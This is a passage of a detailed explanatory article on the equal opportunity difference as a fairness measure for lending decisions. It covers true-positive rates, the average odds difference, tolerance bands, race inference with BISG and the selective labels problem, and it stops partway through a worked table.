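# Equal opportunity difference: comparing true-positive rates across groups and choosing a tolerance around zero

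## What the equal opportunity difference measures

The equal opportunity difference (EOD) measures fairness between two groups of people who face the same yes-or-no decision. Among the people for whom yes would have been the right answer, it compares the share in each group who got a yes. In lending, those people are the applicants who would repay the loan. If a lender approves 72% of them in one group and 80% in the other, the EOD is 0.72 − 0.80 = −0.08.

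Machine learning researchers use the measure to audit models that score applicants, though the arithmetic is the same when a loan officer decides. It is based on a criterion called equal opportunity, which requires the two groups' true-positive rates to be equal. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey of methods for making such models fairer, counted 90 uses of equal opportunity and 52 of equalized odds, a stricter criterion that also compares the groups' approval rates among applicants who would default.

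### Four outcomes and four rates

A lender, for example, must approve or refuse each loan application. Some applicants would repay and the rest would default, so each decision has one of four possible outcomes. Approving someone who would repay is a true positive, and refusing that person is a false negative. Approving someone who would default is a false positive, and refusing that person is a true negative. "Positive" here means approval. A qualified applicant is one who would repay, regardless of what the lender decides or how strong the application looks.

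Now take an invented lender with 5,000 applicants. The protected group is the one whose treatment is in question, and the unprotected group serves as the comparison. (Software often has "unprivileged" and "privileged" for the same pair.)

| | Protected group | Unprotected group |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positives, TP) | 360 | 2,400 |
| Would repay, refused (false negatives, FN) | 140 | 600 |
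| Would default, approved (false positives, FP) | 100 | 300 |
| Would default, refused (true negatives, TN) | 400 | 700 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 4,000 |

A real lender could not fill in this whole table. It learns who repays only among the people it lends to, so it cannot directly count the 140 and the 600. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) raises this problem for loans in particular. For the definitions, we can assume that the lender knows both numbers.

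Four rates follow from the counts.

| Rate | Formula | Protected | Unprotected | Protected minus unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.72 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| False-negative rate (FNR) | FN / (TP + FN) | 0.28 | 0.20 | +0.08 |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Approval rate | (TP + FP) / all applicants | 0.46 | 0.675 | −0.215 |

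The TPR is the share of qualified applicants whom the lender approves, and the FNR is the share whom it refuses. The two always sum to 1, so the FNR adds no information, but it is sometimes easier to understand. This lender refuses 28 of every 100 qualified protected applicants and 20 of every 100 qualified unprotected ones. Raw counts would give the opposite impression, with 600 wrongful refusals in the unprotected group and 140 in the protected group, because the unprotected group has six times as many qualified applicants.

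### The definition, its range and its sign

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave the criterion its present form. They require that people who would pay back a loan have the same chance of getting one in either group:

Pr(approved | would repay, protected) = Pr(approved | would repay, unprotected)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each side is one group's TPR. Applicants who would default do not enter into it. The EOD is the amount by which the equation fails:

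EOD = TPR of the protected group − TPR of the unprotected group

For the example lender, the equal opportunity difference is −0.08, a gap of eight percentage points. If the lender approved qualified protected applicants at the unprotected group's rate, 40 more of the 500 would have loans (0.08 × 500 = 40).

The EOD ranges from −1, where the lender approves every qualified applicant in the unprotected group and none in the protected group, to 1, where it does the reverse. Zero means only that the TPRs are equal. A lender that predicts every default correctly has an EOD of zero, but so does one that approves everybody or refuses everybody. It is therefore useful to look at the two TPRs as well as the gap. TPRs of 0.12 for the protected group and 0.20 for the unprotected group also give an EOD of −0.08, but the lender then approves qualified protected applicants only 60% as often as qualified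 unprotected applicants, compared with 90% as often in the example.

Under the definition above, a negative EOD means that qualified applicants in the protected group are approved less often than other qualified applicants. AIF360, IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, subtracts in the same order. *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (2022) instead subtracts the unprivileged group's rate from the privileged group's, which would change the example lender's figure to +0.08. The Alan Turing Institute's *Equal Opportunity Difference* describes a version that takes the largest TPR gap across all groups, which is useful when there are more than two groups but doesn't show which group is worse off.

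*A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naive Bayes* (2026) defines the EOD as unprivileged minus privileged but mistakenly interprets a positive value as an advantage for the privileged group. On that reading, the example lender's −0.08 would mean that it favours the group it approves less often. Readers of a published EOD should check the order of subtraction or, better, find the two TPRs.

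### Why not compare approval rates?

Demographic parity is a simpler test that requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. The example lender fails it, approving 46% of protected applicants and 67.5% of unprotected ones. This 21.5-point gap is much larger than the eight-point gap between the TPRs.

The two gaps differ because a group's approval rate depends partly on how many of its members would repay. Call that share the base rate. It is 0.50 in the protected group and 0.75 in the unprotected group. Then, for each group,

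approval rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

which for the protected group gives 0.50 × 0.72 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.46. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) uses this identity to split an approval gap into three parts. With the protected group's base rate as the weight, the lender's −0.215 is made up of −0.040 from the difference in TPRs, −0.050 from the difference in FPRs and −0.125 from the difference in base rates. So well over half of the approval gap comes from the base rates, and a lender could close the TPR gap completely and still be far from demographic parity.

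Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity as an alternative to demographic parity, to which they had two objections that the example can illustrate. The first is that a lender can satisfy demographic parity by approving the wrong people. Suppose this lender approves another 215 protected applicants, all of whom would default. Approval rates are now 67.5% in both groups, yet the same 140 qualified people still have no loan and the EOD is still −0.08. Hardt and colleagues point out that this can happen without malice when there is little data on a group to learn from.

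Another objection to demographic parity is that it rules out even a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. Suppose 50% of protected applicants and 75% of unprotected applicants would repay a loan. A lender that could foresee every default would approve exactly those shares, so it would miss demographic parity by 25 percentage points. Its true-positive rate would be 1 in both groups, so its equal opportunity difference would be zero.

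The case for demographic parity is stronger when the repayment record is suspect. Hilde Weerts's online text *Philosophy* explains that some scholars defend it when the gap in base rates comes from faulty measurement or earlier injustice, although equalizing approval rates may still lead to approving the wrong people. Demographic parity also needs no outcome data, an advantage that Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017) mention for credit among other fields in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*. The EOD does depend on outcome data, so any error in the record of who repaid carries over into it. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge this and tell users to choose a reliable outcome variable. They offer their criterion as a way to find problems that deserve a closer look, not as proof of fairness or unfairness.

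### An older idea under the same name

The criterion is much older than 2016. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, traced it to educational testing in the early 1970s, during a decade of argument about biased tests set off by the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Nancy Cole even called it the "equal opportunity model" in *Bias in Selection*, a 1972 report from the American College Testing Program. She was writing about selection for college places and jobs, and defined success as performance above a pass mark. Under her model, if applicants who could succeed have a 0.80 chance of selection in one group, they must have a 0.80 chance in the other.

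In one of Cole's worked cases, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. A given test score predicts the same later performance in both groups, but only about 31% of the minority applicants would succeed, against 50% of the majority. Selecting the applicants with the highest predicted performance sets one cutoff for everyone and admits 4.5% of the minority applicants and 23.9% of the majority. Cole's model sets a lower cutoff for the minority group and a slightly higher one for the majority, so that applicants who could succeed have a 0.32 chance of selection in either group. It admits 16.4% of the minority applicants and about 21% of the majority. The admission rates still differ, as approval rates would under equal opportunity in lending.

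Selecting this way lowers the expected success rate among those selected, from 0.88 to 0.81 in the least favourable of Cole's cases. Cole thought it fair for the institution to bear this loss, because otherwise the burden falls on capable applicants. When a test predicts poorly for some group, picking the applicants with the best predictions tends to shut out that group's capable members, who can do nothing about the test. The equal opportunity model requires the institution to select more of them, and the institution can look for a better test if it wants a higher success rate. Hardt and colleagues make much the same argument about lending, where their criterion moves the "burden of uncertainty" from the applicants to the decision maker. Whether one finds this persuasive depends on how one weighs a capable applicant's claim to an equal chance against the selector's interest in choosing people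 who will succeed. Cole thought the applicant's claim strongest for public institutions, and where the investment in each person is not prohibitive.

The statistic is much narrower than what philosophers mean by equality of opportunity, since many of them also ask whether people had a fair chance to become qualified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* recounts Bernard Williams's example of a society that opens its warrior class to anyone strong enough, but where only the rich eat well enough to be strong. Similarly, a lender could have an EOD of zero even if one group has had far fewer chances to build the income and savings that make repayment possible.

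### How close to zero?

The equal opportunity criterion is almost impossible to meet exactly. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two qualified applicants in one group and three in the other. The first group's TPR can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the second's can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the rates match only if the lender approves all five people or none of them. Larger groups have finer steps (one decision moves the TPR of the example lender's protected group by 0.002), but an exact match would still be a coincidence. Even if the rates matched in a sample of applicants, they would almost certainly differ in the population the applicants come from.

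Woodworth and colleagues therefore replace equality with a limit on the size of the gap, for both FPRs and TPRs. They set the limit on rates within each group, not on shares of the whole applicant pool, because a limit on shares would barely protect a small group. If qualified protected applicants made up 1% of the pool, a lender could refuse all of them and change the overall share of approvals by only 0.01.

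The definition works with any limit, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one to use. The example lender's difference of −0.08 is acceptable under the common band of −0.1 to 0.1 but unacceptable under a band of −0.05 to 0.05, although the same 140 qualified people go without a loan under both. Someone therefore has to choose the limit and justify the choice.

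## Choosing between the equal opportunity difference and the average odds difference

Before setting a limit, a lender must choose which statistic to limit. The EOD covers only applicants who would repay. The average odds difference (AOD), which toolkits such as AIF360 also offer, covers those who would default as well. The two can give very different results for the same lender, and the choice between them depends mostly on what happens to people who get a loan they cannot repay.

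### Equalized odds and the AOD

The AOD belongs to a criterion called equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues defined alongside equal opportunity. Among applicants with the same outcome, group membership should make no difference to the chance of approval. Since there are two outcomes, this gives two conditions. One is equal opportunity, and the other is the same requirement for applicants who would default:

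Pr(approved | would default, protected) = Pr(approved | would default, unprotected)

This second condition requires equal FPRs, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) calls it predictive equality. (Some papers use "separation" or "error rate balance" for the pair.) The AOD is the average of the two gaps:

AOD = ½ × [(FPR protected − FPR unprotected) + (TPR protected − TPR unprotected)]

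The example lender has an FPR gap of −0.10 (0.20 against 0.30) and a TPR gap of −0.08, so

AOD = ½ × (−0.10 − 0.08) = −0.09

This is close to the EOD of −0.08 only because the two gaps happen to have the same sign and almost the same size.

The AOD is also the gap in approval rates that the lender would have if half of each group would repay, because each group's approval rate would then be the average of its TPR and FPR. In this example, those rates would be 46% and 55%. The AOD removes the effect of unequal base rates, but it still counts an approval in a group's favour whether or not the applicant would repay. The example lender approves a smaller share of would-be defaulters in the protected group, and the AOD treats this as a disadvantage to that group, although applicants who avoided a default because they were refused might disagree.

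### In what sense equal opportunity is a relaxation

Hardt and colleagues correctly call the equal opportunity criterion a "relaxation" of the equalized odds criterion. Each group can be plotted as a point on a graph, with its FPR on the horizontal axis and its TPR on the vertical axis. The example lender's groups are at (0.20, 0.72) and (0.30, 0.80). Equalized odds requires the two points to coincide, while equal opportunity only requires them to be at the same height. Any lender that meets equalized odds therefore meets equal opportunity, "though not vice versa", as *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes.

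A small AOD doesn't guarantee a small EOD, because the AOD averages the signed gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates, and a negative gap can cancel a positive one.

Suppose the example lender keeps its rates for the unprotected group (a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.30) but has a TPR of 0.65 and an FPR of 0.45 for the protected group. The TPR difference is −0.15 and the FPR difference is +0.15, so the AOD is zero. Yet at the protected group's rates, the lender refuses 175 of the 500 qualified protected applicants, instead of 100 at the unprotected group's rates, and approves 225 of the 500 who would default, instead of 150. It is much worse at telling good risks from bad ones in the protected group. This can easily happen when a model has little useful information about a group, so the AOD can be zero in a case that an auditor would particularly want to catch.

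*FairBalance* (2021) explains that an AOD of zero means only that the sum of the TPR and the FPR is the same in both groups (here, 1.10). AIF360's documentation wrongly states that a value of 0 "indicates equality of odds", and the Alan Turing Institute's *Average Odds Difference* also wrongly describes it as perfect fairness under that criterion. Holistic AI's reference page, *holisticai.bias.metrics.average_odds_diff*, gives −0.1 to 0.1 as the acceptable range, so the lender above would pass easily.

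Gaps of different sizes can also partly cancel. *Fairness Metrics* illustrates a failure of equalized odds with an example in which an orange group has a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.2, and a blue group has 0.4 for both. With blue as the protected group, the TPR difference is −0.30 and the FPR difference is +0.20, so the AOD is only −0.05.

The EOD can also be small when the AOD is not. Suppose the TPR is 0.80 in both groups, but the FPR is 0.60 in the protected group and 0.30 in the unprotected group. The EOD is zero because it compares only TPRs, while the AOD is 0.15. The lender approves 300 of the 500 protected applicants who would default, twice as many as it would at the unprotected group's rate.

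In general, an AOD of zero is compatible with any EOD from −1 to 1, and an EOD of zero is compatible with any AOD from −0.5 to 0.5. A report that gives both does let the reader recover the missing piece, since

FPR difference = 2 × AOD − EOD

If both statistics are zero, the FPR difference must be zero too and equalized odds holds.

The discussion so far treats approval as the positive decision and repayment as the positive outcome. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026), a study of credit-default prediction, makes default the positive label, so its equal opportunity measure compares how often the model identifies actual defaulters in each group. The example lender refuses 80% of would-be defaulters in the protected group and 70% in the unprotected group, so its EOD under that coding would be +0.10. This is our FPR difference with the sign reversed, and it doesn't measure how the lender treats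 qualified applicants. The AOD would only change sign, from −0.09 to +0.09, because it uses both gaps under either coding. Anyone using an EOD from a credit-risk model needs to know which outcome the modellers coded as 1.

### Versions that do not cancel

The simplest repair is to drop the signs before averaging:

average absolute odds difference = ½ × (|FPR difference| + |TPR difference|)

AIF360 calls the average absolute odds difference "average odds error". It runs from 0 to 1, and IBM's *Average absolute odds difference metric* (2025) gives 0 as the best score. The metric averages the absolute TPR and FPR differences, neither of which can be negative, so a score of 0 means equalized odds. For the same reason, |EOD| can be at most twice the score. A lender with a score of 0.10 could have a TPR gap of 0.20 if its FPRs were equal across groups.

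The absolute values have to go inside the sum so that opposite gaps don't cancel. In *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021) describe their measure as an average absolute difference but put the absolute value outside the sum. Their formula uses FNRs but can be rearranged to give |AOD|, so opposite gaps still cancel.

Fairlearn, another open-source toolkit, has an "equalized odds difference" that by default is the larger of the absolute TPR and FPR gaps. Limiting it to 0.10 keeps both gaps, and therefore the EOD, within 0.10 of zero. Users can choose the mean of the two gaps instead. With more than two groups, each gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates.

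The averaging option came from a contributor who wanted Fairlearn to include the average odds difference. In the discussion under Fairlearn's *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, one maintainer pointed out that AIF360's version lets differences with opposite signs cancel. Another was "very surprised" by this, since the two rates are considered separately to avoid such cancellation. The discussion also includes advice to report the two error rates as separate metrics so that any trade-off between them is plain, which is probably better than using any of the formulas.

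| Lender | EOD (TPR difference) | FPR difference | AOD | Average absolute odds difference | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example lender | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Opposite gaps | −0.15 | +0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Equal TPRs | 0 | +0.30 | +0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Blue and orange groups in *Fairness Metrics* | −0.30 | +0.20 | −0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The repaired versions don't show the direction of the gap. The lender with opposite gaps and the lender with equal TPRs both have an average absolute odds difference of 0.15, but the first refuses qualified applicants more often in the protected group, while the second refuses them equally often in both groups. A reader who sees only the 0.15 cannot tell which problem needs fixing.

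### The case for looking only at people who would repay

The argument for the EOD assumes that approval is a benefit and that the wrong to avoid is refusing people who would have repaid. Ramnarayan (2018), in *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning*, recommends equal opportunity when unfair refusals worry us more than unfair approvals. Similarly, Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* describes equal opportunity as useful when the historical data are sound and wrongly approving someone is likely to do far less harm than wrongly refusing them. It suggests equalized odds when both errors matter about equally.

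Equal opportunity also leaves a lender more freedom, because it sets one condition instead of two. To close its FPR gap as well, the example lender could approve 50 more protected applicants who would default, but that would not help the qualified people it now refuses. It could instead refuse 100 more of the unprotected applicants who would default, but it cannot pick them out reliably, or it would presumably have refused them already. Hardt and colleagues add that a lender can equalize the TPRs with a separate score cutoff for each group, whereas equalizing both rates may mean deciding some cases at random. They expect equal opportunity, the weaker criterion, to allow better predictions overall. The section on closing the gap covers what each criterion costs in profit.

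*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) sets out what a bank has to assume if it adopts equal opportunity between men and women. One assumption is that a loan is worth the same to everyone. Another is that only people who repay have a legitimate claim, so the bank need not consider the consequences for people who don't repay.

Ramnarayan disputes the assumption of equal worth. Money matters more to people who have less of it, so refusing a poor qualified applicant does more harm than refusing a rich one. If one group is poorer, equal FNRs then mean unequal harm, and Ramnarayan proposes weighting each refusal by its effect on someone with that income. This is a good objection, but it doesn't help us choose between the EOD and the AOD, since both count every qualified applicant equally. The assumption about people who default matters more for that choice.

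### When approval does harm

Kozodoi and colleagues prefer equalized odds for credit scoring because getting a loan is not always better for the applicant. Someone wrongly refused a loan misses an opportunity, but someone who gets a loan they cannot repay ends up in debt and will find it harder to borrow in future, which can be worse. The researchers would not use equalized odds where one outcome is always better for the applicant, such as in college admission.

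An EOD can also improve for a bad reason. If a lender underestimates default risk in the protected group, it approves more of that group's applicants, both those who would repay and those who would default. The group's TPR rises and a negative EOD moves towards zero, but the EOD does not reflect the extra defaults.

Lenders sometimes underestimate a group's risk. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a large US online lending platform. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained their own model on the same information, without race or gender. It clearly underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default. Adding race to the model corrected this and would have lowered the approval rate for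 Black applicants by three percentage points, though US law does not allow lenders to use such a model. The audit mainly found that Black borrowers paid lower interest rates than their risk implied, so it is not direct evidence of a gap in FPRs. But the same error in an approval model would raise a group's FPR.

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, argued that predicting how a fairness criterion will affect a group requires a model of what happens after the decision. They measured the effect of a loan by the change in the borrower's credit score. Jorgensen, Richert and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Fair*, used this idea to test whether models that meet a fairness criterion leave the disadvantaged group better off.

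They used US credit score data for 2003 to simulate 100,000 loan applicants, 12% of them Black and 88% White. Only 34% of the Black applicants would repay. They trained models to predict repayment from credit score and race, first without fairness constraints and then under each of five constraints. Approved applicants gained 75 points on their credit score if they repaid and lost 150 if they defaulted, while refused applicants' scores stayed the same.

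The constraints reduced the disparities they targeted. For example, the equal opportunity constraint cut the decision tree's TPR gap from 23.8 percentage points to 1.9, while accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.6%. But most of the constrained models left Black applicants worse off than the unconstrained ones did, while White applicants did well under every model. Demographic parity was the worst for Black applicants, followed by equal opportunity, equal FPRs and equalized odds. Only the unconstrained models and those with a constraint on overall error rates had a positive average effect on Black applicants' scores.

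Much of this follows from the point values. If p is the chance that an applicant repays, a loan raises the expected score only when 75p is more than 150(1 − p), or when p is above two-thirds. If a constraint makes the lender approve more people from a group with low repayment rates, the lender will soon be approving applicants below that threshold. Jorgensen and colleagues also tried other weights, with some random variation around them. When a repaid loan added about 100 points and a default subtracted about 100, the break-even chance fell to one-half. Only demographic parity then lowered Black applicants' scores on average, though equal opportunity, equal FPRs and equalized odds still did worse than no constraint. With a gain of about 150 and a loss of about 75, the models differed much less, again except for demographic parity. The experiment shows that approval is not always a benefit,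 but how much harm a criterion does depends on how bad a default is compared with how good a repaid loan is. Credit scores are also a narrow measure of that because they leave out whatever the borrower did with the money.

Equalized odds also did more damage than no constraint in these results, though less than equal opportunity. A likely explanation is that Black applicants had lower scores, so the unconstrained models approved few who would default, and closing the FPR gap meant approving more of them. A low FPR in their own group protects borrowers from bad loans, but a small difference between groups doesn't guarantee a low FPR. The example lender would face the same problem if it tried to bring its AOD to zero, since the AOD would move closer to zero with every additional protected applicant who got a loan and defaulted.

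*Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) reached a more hopeful result in a simulation that used the same roughly 300,000 credit scores but followed the groups as they changed in response to lending decisions. Equal opportunity improved both groups and led them to a good long-run state. Even demographic parity eventually did so, after temporarily harming the advantaged group. The disagreement is hard to settle with simulations because each makes its own assumptions about how a loan changes a borrower's prospects. A lender with records of its past borrowers' outcomes can better check which assumptions fit them.

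### Which statistic for which decision

Mahoney, Varshney and Hind (2020), in *AI Fairness*, a guide to AIF360, base the choice on how far one trusts the data. They recommend the average odds metrics to users who think the data reflect real differences between groups, and demographic parity to those who think the groups have equal ability and the data are distorted. Equal opportunity falls somewhere in between. They also advise using several metrics, chosen with subject experts and stakeholders. But trust in the data doesn't determine whether a mistaken approval hurts anyone, so the guide below starts with the type of decision.

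| Type of decision | Effect of a mistaken yes on the person | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| An opportunity with little downside, such as a job interview | Usually small | EOD, with both TPRs |
| A loan that is costly to default on | Debt and a damaged credit record | EOD and FPR difference, with all four rates |
| A penalty or warning flag, such as a prediction of reoffending (here "yes" means the flag) | Unjustified suspicion or punishment | FPR difference first, then TPR difference |
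| Any decision where both errors matter about equally and a policy needs a single number | Comparable to a mistaken no | The larger of the two gaps, as in Fairlearn |
| Any decision where the outcome record is unreliable | Hard to measure | Approval rates as well, with a warning about the EOD and the AOD |

For most consumer lending, this means using the EOD to check for unfair refusals and looking at the protected group's FPR separately to check for harmful approvals. The plain AOD can roughly indicate which group the lender favours when both gaps have the same sign. It should not be the only figure in an audit, because an AOD near zero can mean either that the lender treats the groups alike or that it makes more mistakes of both kinds in one of them.

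## Computing the difference from loan records

To compute an EOD, an analyst decides what counts as repaying, puts each applicant in a group, sets the approval rule, counts each group's qualified applicants and the approvals among them, and subtracts one group's TPR from the other's. The arithmetic is easy, but two of the inputs are usually missing. Lenders never see whether the people they refused would have repaid, and US lenders outside the mortgage market generally don't know their applicants' race.

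### Defining "would repay"

Loan records contain dates and payments, so someone has to decide how late a payment must be to count as a default and how long to watch for one. *Assessing and mitigating unfairness in credit models with the Fairlearn toolkit* (Dudík, Chen and colleagues, 2020) counts borrowers who fall more than 90 days behind within a year. Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset used for examples in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026), also has a 90-day limit. Fairlearn's *Credit Loan Decisions* is much stricter, treating a default on the next month's credit card payment as a stand-in for a loan default. About 22% of the 30,000 card holders in its public dataset from Taiwan default, compared with 8% of the applicants in Dudík and colleagues' data. The populations differ, but some of the gap may come from people who miss one payment and then catch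 up.

A stricter definition of "qualified" excludes late payers. If the lender refuses late payers more often in one group than in the other, this changes the EOD even though the lender's decisions stay the same. Computing the EOD with both a 30-day and a 90-day limit on late payments is a simple check. If the two results are far apart, the finding depends on whether late payers should count as qualified, and readers should know that.

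Including loans that haven't completed the watching period causes a different error. Few loans made three months ago can be 90 days overdue yet, so including them counts future defaulters as repayers. The default rate then drops off for the most recent months of lending. Using only loans old enough to have completed the period avoids this error but delays the EOD. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that repayment can take years to observe, whereas a lender can compare approval rates immediately.

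Whether someone would repay also depends on the loan. A person who could manage a loan at 8% interest might default on the same loan at 25%. "Would repay" should therefore refer to the loan the person applied for, on the terms the lender would have offered.

Finally, recording errors can differ between groups. Suppose the example lender lets late payers in the unprotected group reschedule, but records a default when protected borrowers are equally late. If it therefore records 40 of the 360 protected borrowers who repaid as defaulters, the group's TPR falls to 320/460, or 0.696, and the EOD goes from −0.08 to −0.104. Errors among refused applicants can instead raise the TPR. If 60 of the 140 qualified people the lender refused took a more expensive loan elsewhere and defaulted on it, an analyst might classify them as unqualified. The TPR would then appear to be 360/440, or 0.818, and the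 EOD would be +0.018.

Both errors matter because they are related to the lender's decision. If the records wrongly showed a default for 10% of all qualified protected applicants, regardless of the decision, the counts would be 324 approved and 126 refused, and the TPR would still be 0.72. Recording defaulters as repayers distorts the TPR even when it is unrelated to the decision, because it mixes some of the group's FPR into it. Repayment data alone can't reveal these errors, but an auditor can check whether, among equally late borrowers, the lender recorded defaults equally often in each group.

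### Assigning applicants to groups

US law generally bars lenders from collecting race and ethnicity for loans other than mortgages, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, explain. Mortgage lenders, by contrast, have to collect and report them. Everyone else who wants to audit a loan book by race has to infer it, usually with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). BISG starts with the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname, according to the census, and adjusts it for the applicant's address:

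P(race | surname, address) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(address | race)

Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are White, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 2 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 White Americans. BISG then gives a two-thirds chance that the applicant is Black. The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surnames are unrelated to addresses, which isn't true if relatives live near each other.

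Regulators have relied on BISG in large cases, including the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*). But it often misclassifies individuals. *STRATA* (2025) reports an error rate of 15.1% for Florida voters, and BISG missed 99% of the people in the "Other" category.

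Even a much lower error rate can seriously distort an EOD. Suppose an analyst misclassifies 150 of the example lender's 500 qualified protected applicants and 150 of its 3,000 qualified unprotected ones, and that these errors are unrelated to who got a loan. The analyst has labelled 91% of the applicants correctly. But the 500 people labelled as protected are now 70% protected and 30% unprotected, so their TPR is 0.70 × 0.72 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.744. The other 3,000 have a TPR of 0.796. The measured EOD is −0.052, about a third smaller than the true −0.08. Xin and colleagues prove a similar result for the regressions that fair-lending analysts often use, where each group's estimated effect becomes a weighted mixture of the true effects.

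In practice, the mistakes are often related to lending outcomes, which can make the measured gap smaller or larger than the true one. For example, BISG identifies Black applicants more easily in mostly Black neighbourhoods. If those neighbourhoods are also poorer, the people it labels as Black will have weaker applications than Black applicants in general, which makes the gap look larger.

Several studies have compared inferred race with something better:

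| Study | Data | Effect on the measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* | Small-business loan applications | BISG understated racial gaps in approval rates by 43% |
| Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* | 54,248 mortgage applications in Los Angeles, with real race and simulated surnames | Three common ways of using BISG all understated the Black–White gap in approval rates |
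| Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026), in *Imputing Race* | 267,212 pandemic relief loans to businesses, with self-reported race | Errors ranged from an overstatement of more than 40% to an understatement of about 30% for the same gap, and some other gaps changed sign |

Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez's results show why a method shouldn't be chosen by how accurately it classifies individuals. They measured gaps between racial groups in the share of borrowers who got their loan from an online "fintech" lender. A version of BISG that also uses first names was the best overall at classifying individuals, but it had the largest error of any method for the gap between Black and Hispanic borrowers and got its direction wrong. BIRDiE, a correction designed for estimating gaps, came within a few percentage points of the true gaps among White, Black and Hispanic borrowers but was less accurate for gaps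 involving Asian borrowers. It assumes that surnames don't predict the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. The researchers suspect that this fails for Asian borrowers because their surnames often indicate a country of origin, and economic circumstances differ widely between those countries' communities.

Fisher and colleagues had more success with regression on the race probabilities, after adjusting the assumed racial mix to applicants' incomes. The true Black approval rate was 86.9% of the White rate. Weighting each decision by the standard BISG probabilities gave a typical error of 10.6 percentage points in this ratio, and their method reduced it to 2.2 points. However, they generated the surnames themselves in a way that satisfied one of the method's main assumptions, so the improvement could be smaller with real names.

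None of these studies measured an EOD, so their percentages don't apply directly to it. Kallus and colleagues analysed TPR gaps and showed that a lender generally cannot determine the true gap from names and addresses, however much data it has. They recommend computing the full range of gaps consistent with the data. A lender that also offers mortgages could test its inferences on customers whose race it knows, although mortgage applicants tend to be better off than others.

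Lenders can also compare groups they can observe. The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning* compares TPRs between applicants from low- and moderate-income areas and applicants from other areas. Assigning applicants to these groups requires only an address. The comparison is worthwhile in itself, but the gap could be quite different from the one between racial groups.

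### Fixing the approval cutoff

A credit model usually produces a probability of default, and the lender refuses anyone above a cutoff. The TPRs, and therefore the EOD, depend on that cutoff, so the analyst should use the one that the lender uses or plans to use. Software often assumes 0.5, which is a poor choice when few people default. Where only 8% do, as in Dudík and colleagues' data, a sensible model would give hardly anyone a probability above 0.5. Nearly every applicant would count as approved, both TPRs would be close to 1, and the EOD would be close to zero. An approval rate far above the lender's real one suggests that the analyst has used the wrong cutoff.

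The model's recommendation may also differ from the final decision. If loan officers overturn some refusals, the model and the whole process have different EODs, and computing both shows whether the officers widen the gap. An application should count as approved if the lender offered a loan, whether or not the applicant accepted it. Some outcomes will then be missing, because people who decline an offer leave no repayment record. The applications that Coots and colleagues obtained from their lending platform included some from such people.

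### Counting people whose outcome nobody saw

The TPR's denominator includes every qualified applicant, but the lender can't observe whether applicants who did not get a loan would have repaid it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the lender's decisions determine which outcomes it observes.

Suppose the example lender evaluates its current policy using only the loans it made. It has 460 loans to protected borrowers, of whom 360 repaid, and 2,700 to unprotected borrowers, of whom 2,400 repaid. Everyone in these records was approved, so there are no false negatives, the TPRs are 360/360 and 2,400/2,400, and the EOD is 0. If the lender had refused 490 of the 500 qualified protected applicants, the protected group's TPR would be 10/10 and the EOD would still be 0. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the equal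 opportunity gap among accepted applicants is always zero. A TPR of exactly 1 in every group is a sign that the refused applicants are missing from the data.

The same gap in the data limits outside auditors. Coots and colleagues acknowledge that their audit could assess only prices, not approvals, so a lender that refused minority applicants at random but charged those it approved fairly would pass.

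The error is harder to notice when a lender tests a new model on past loans. The new model would refuse some of those borrowers, so the TPRs look plausible. Suppose the example lender runs this test, and we also know what the new model would do with the qualified applicants whom the old policy refused.

| | Protected group | Unprotected group |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants the old policy approved | 360 | 2,400 |
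| Of these, the new model approves | 324 | 2,160 |
| Qualified applicants the old policy refused | 140 | 600 |
| Of these, the new model approves | 14 | 240 |
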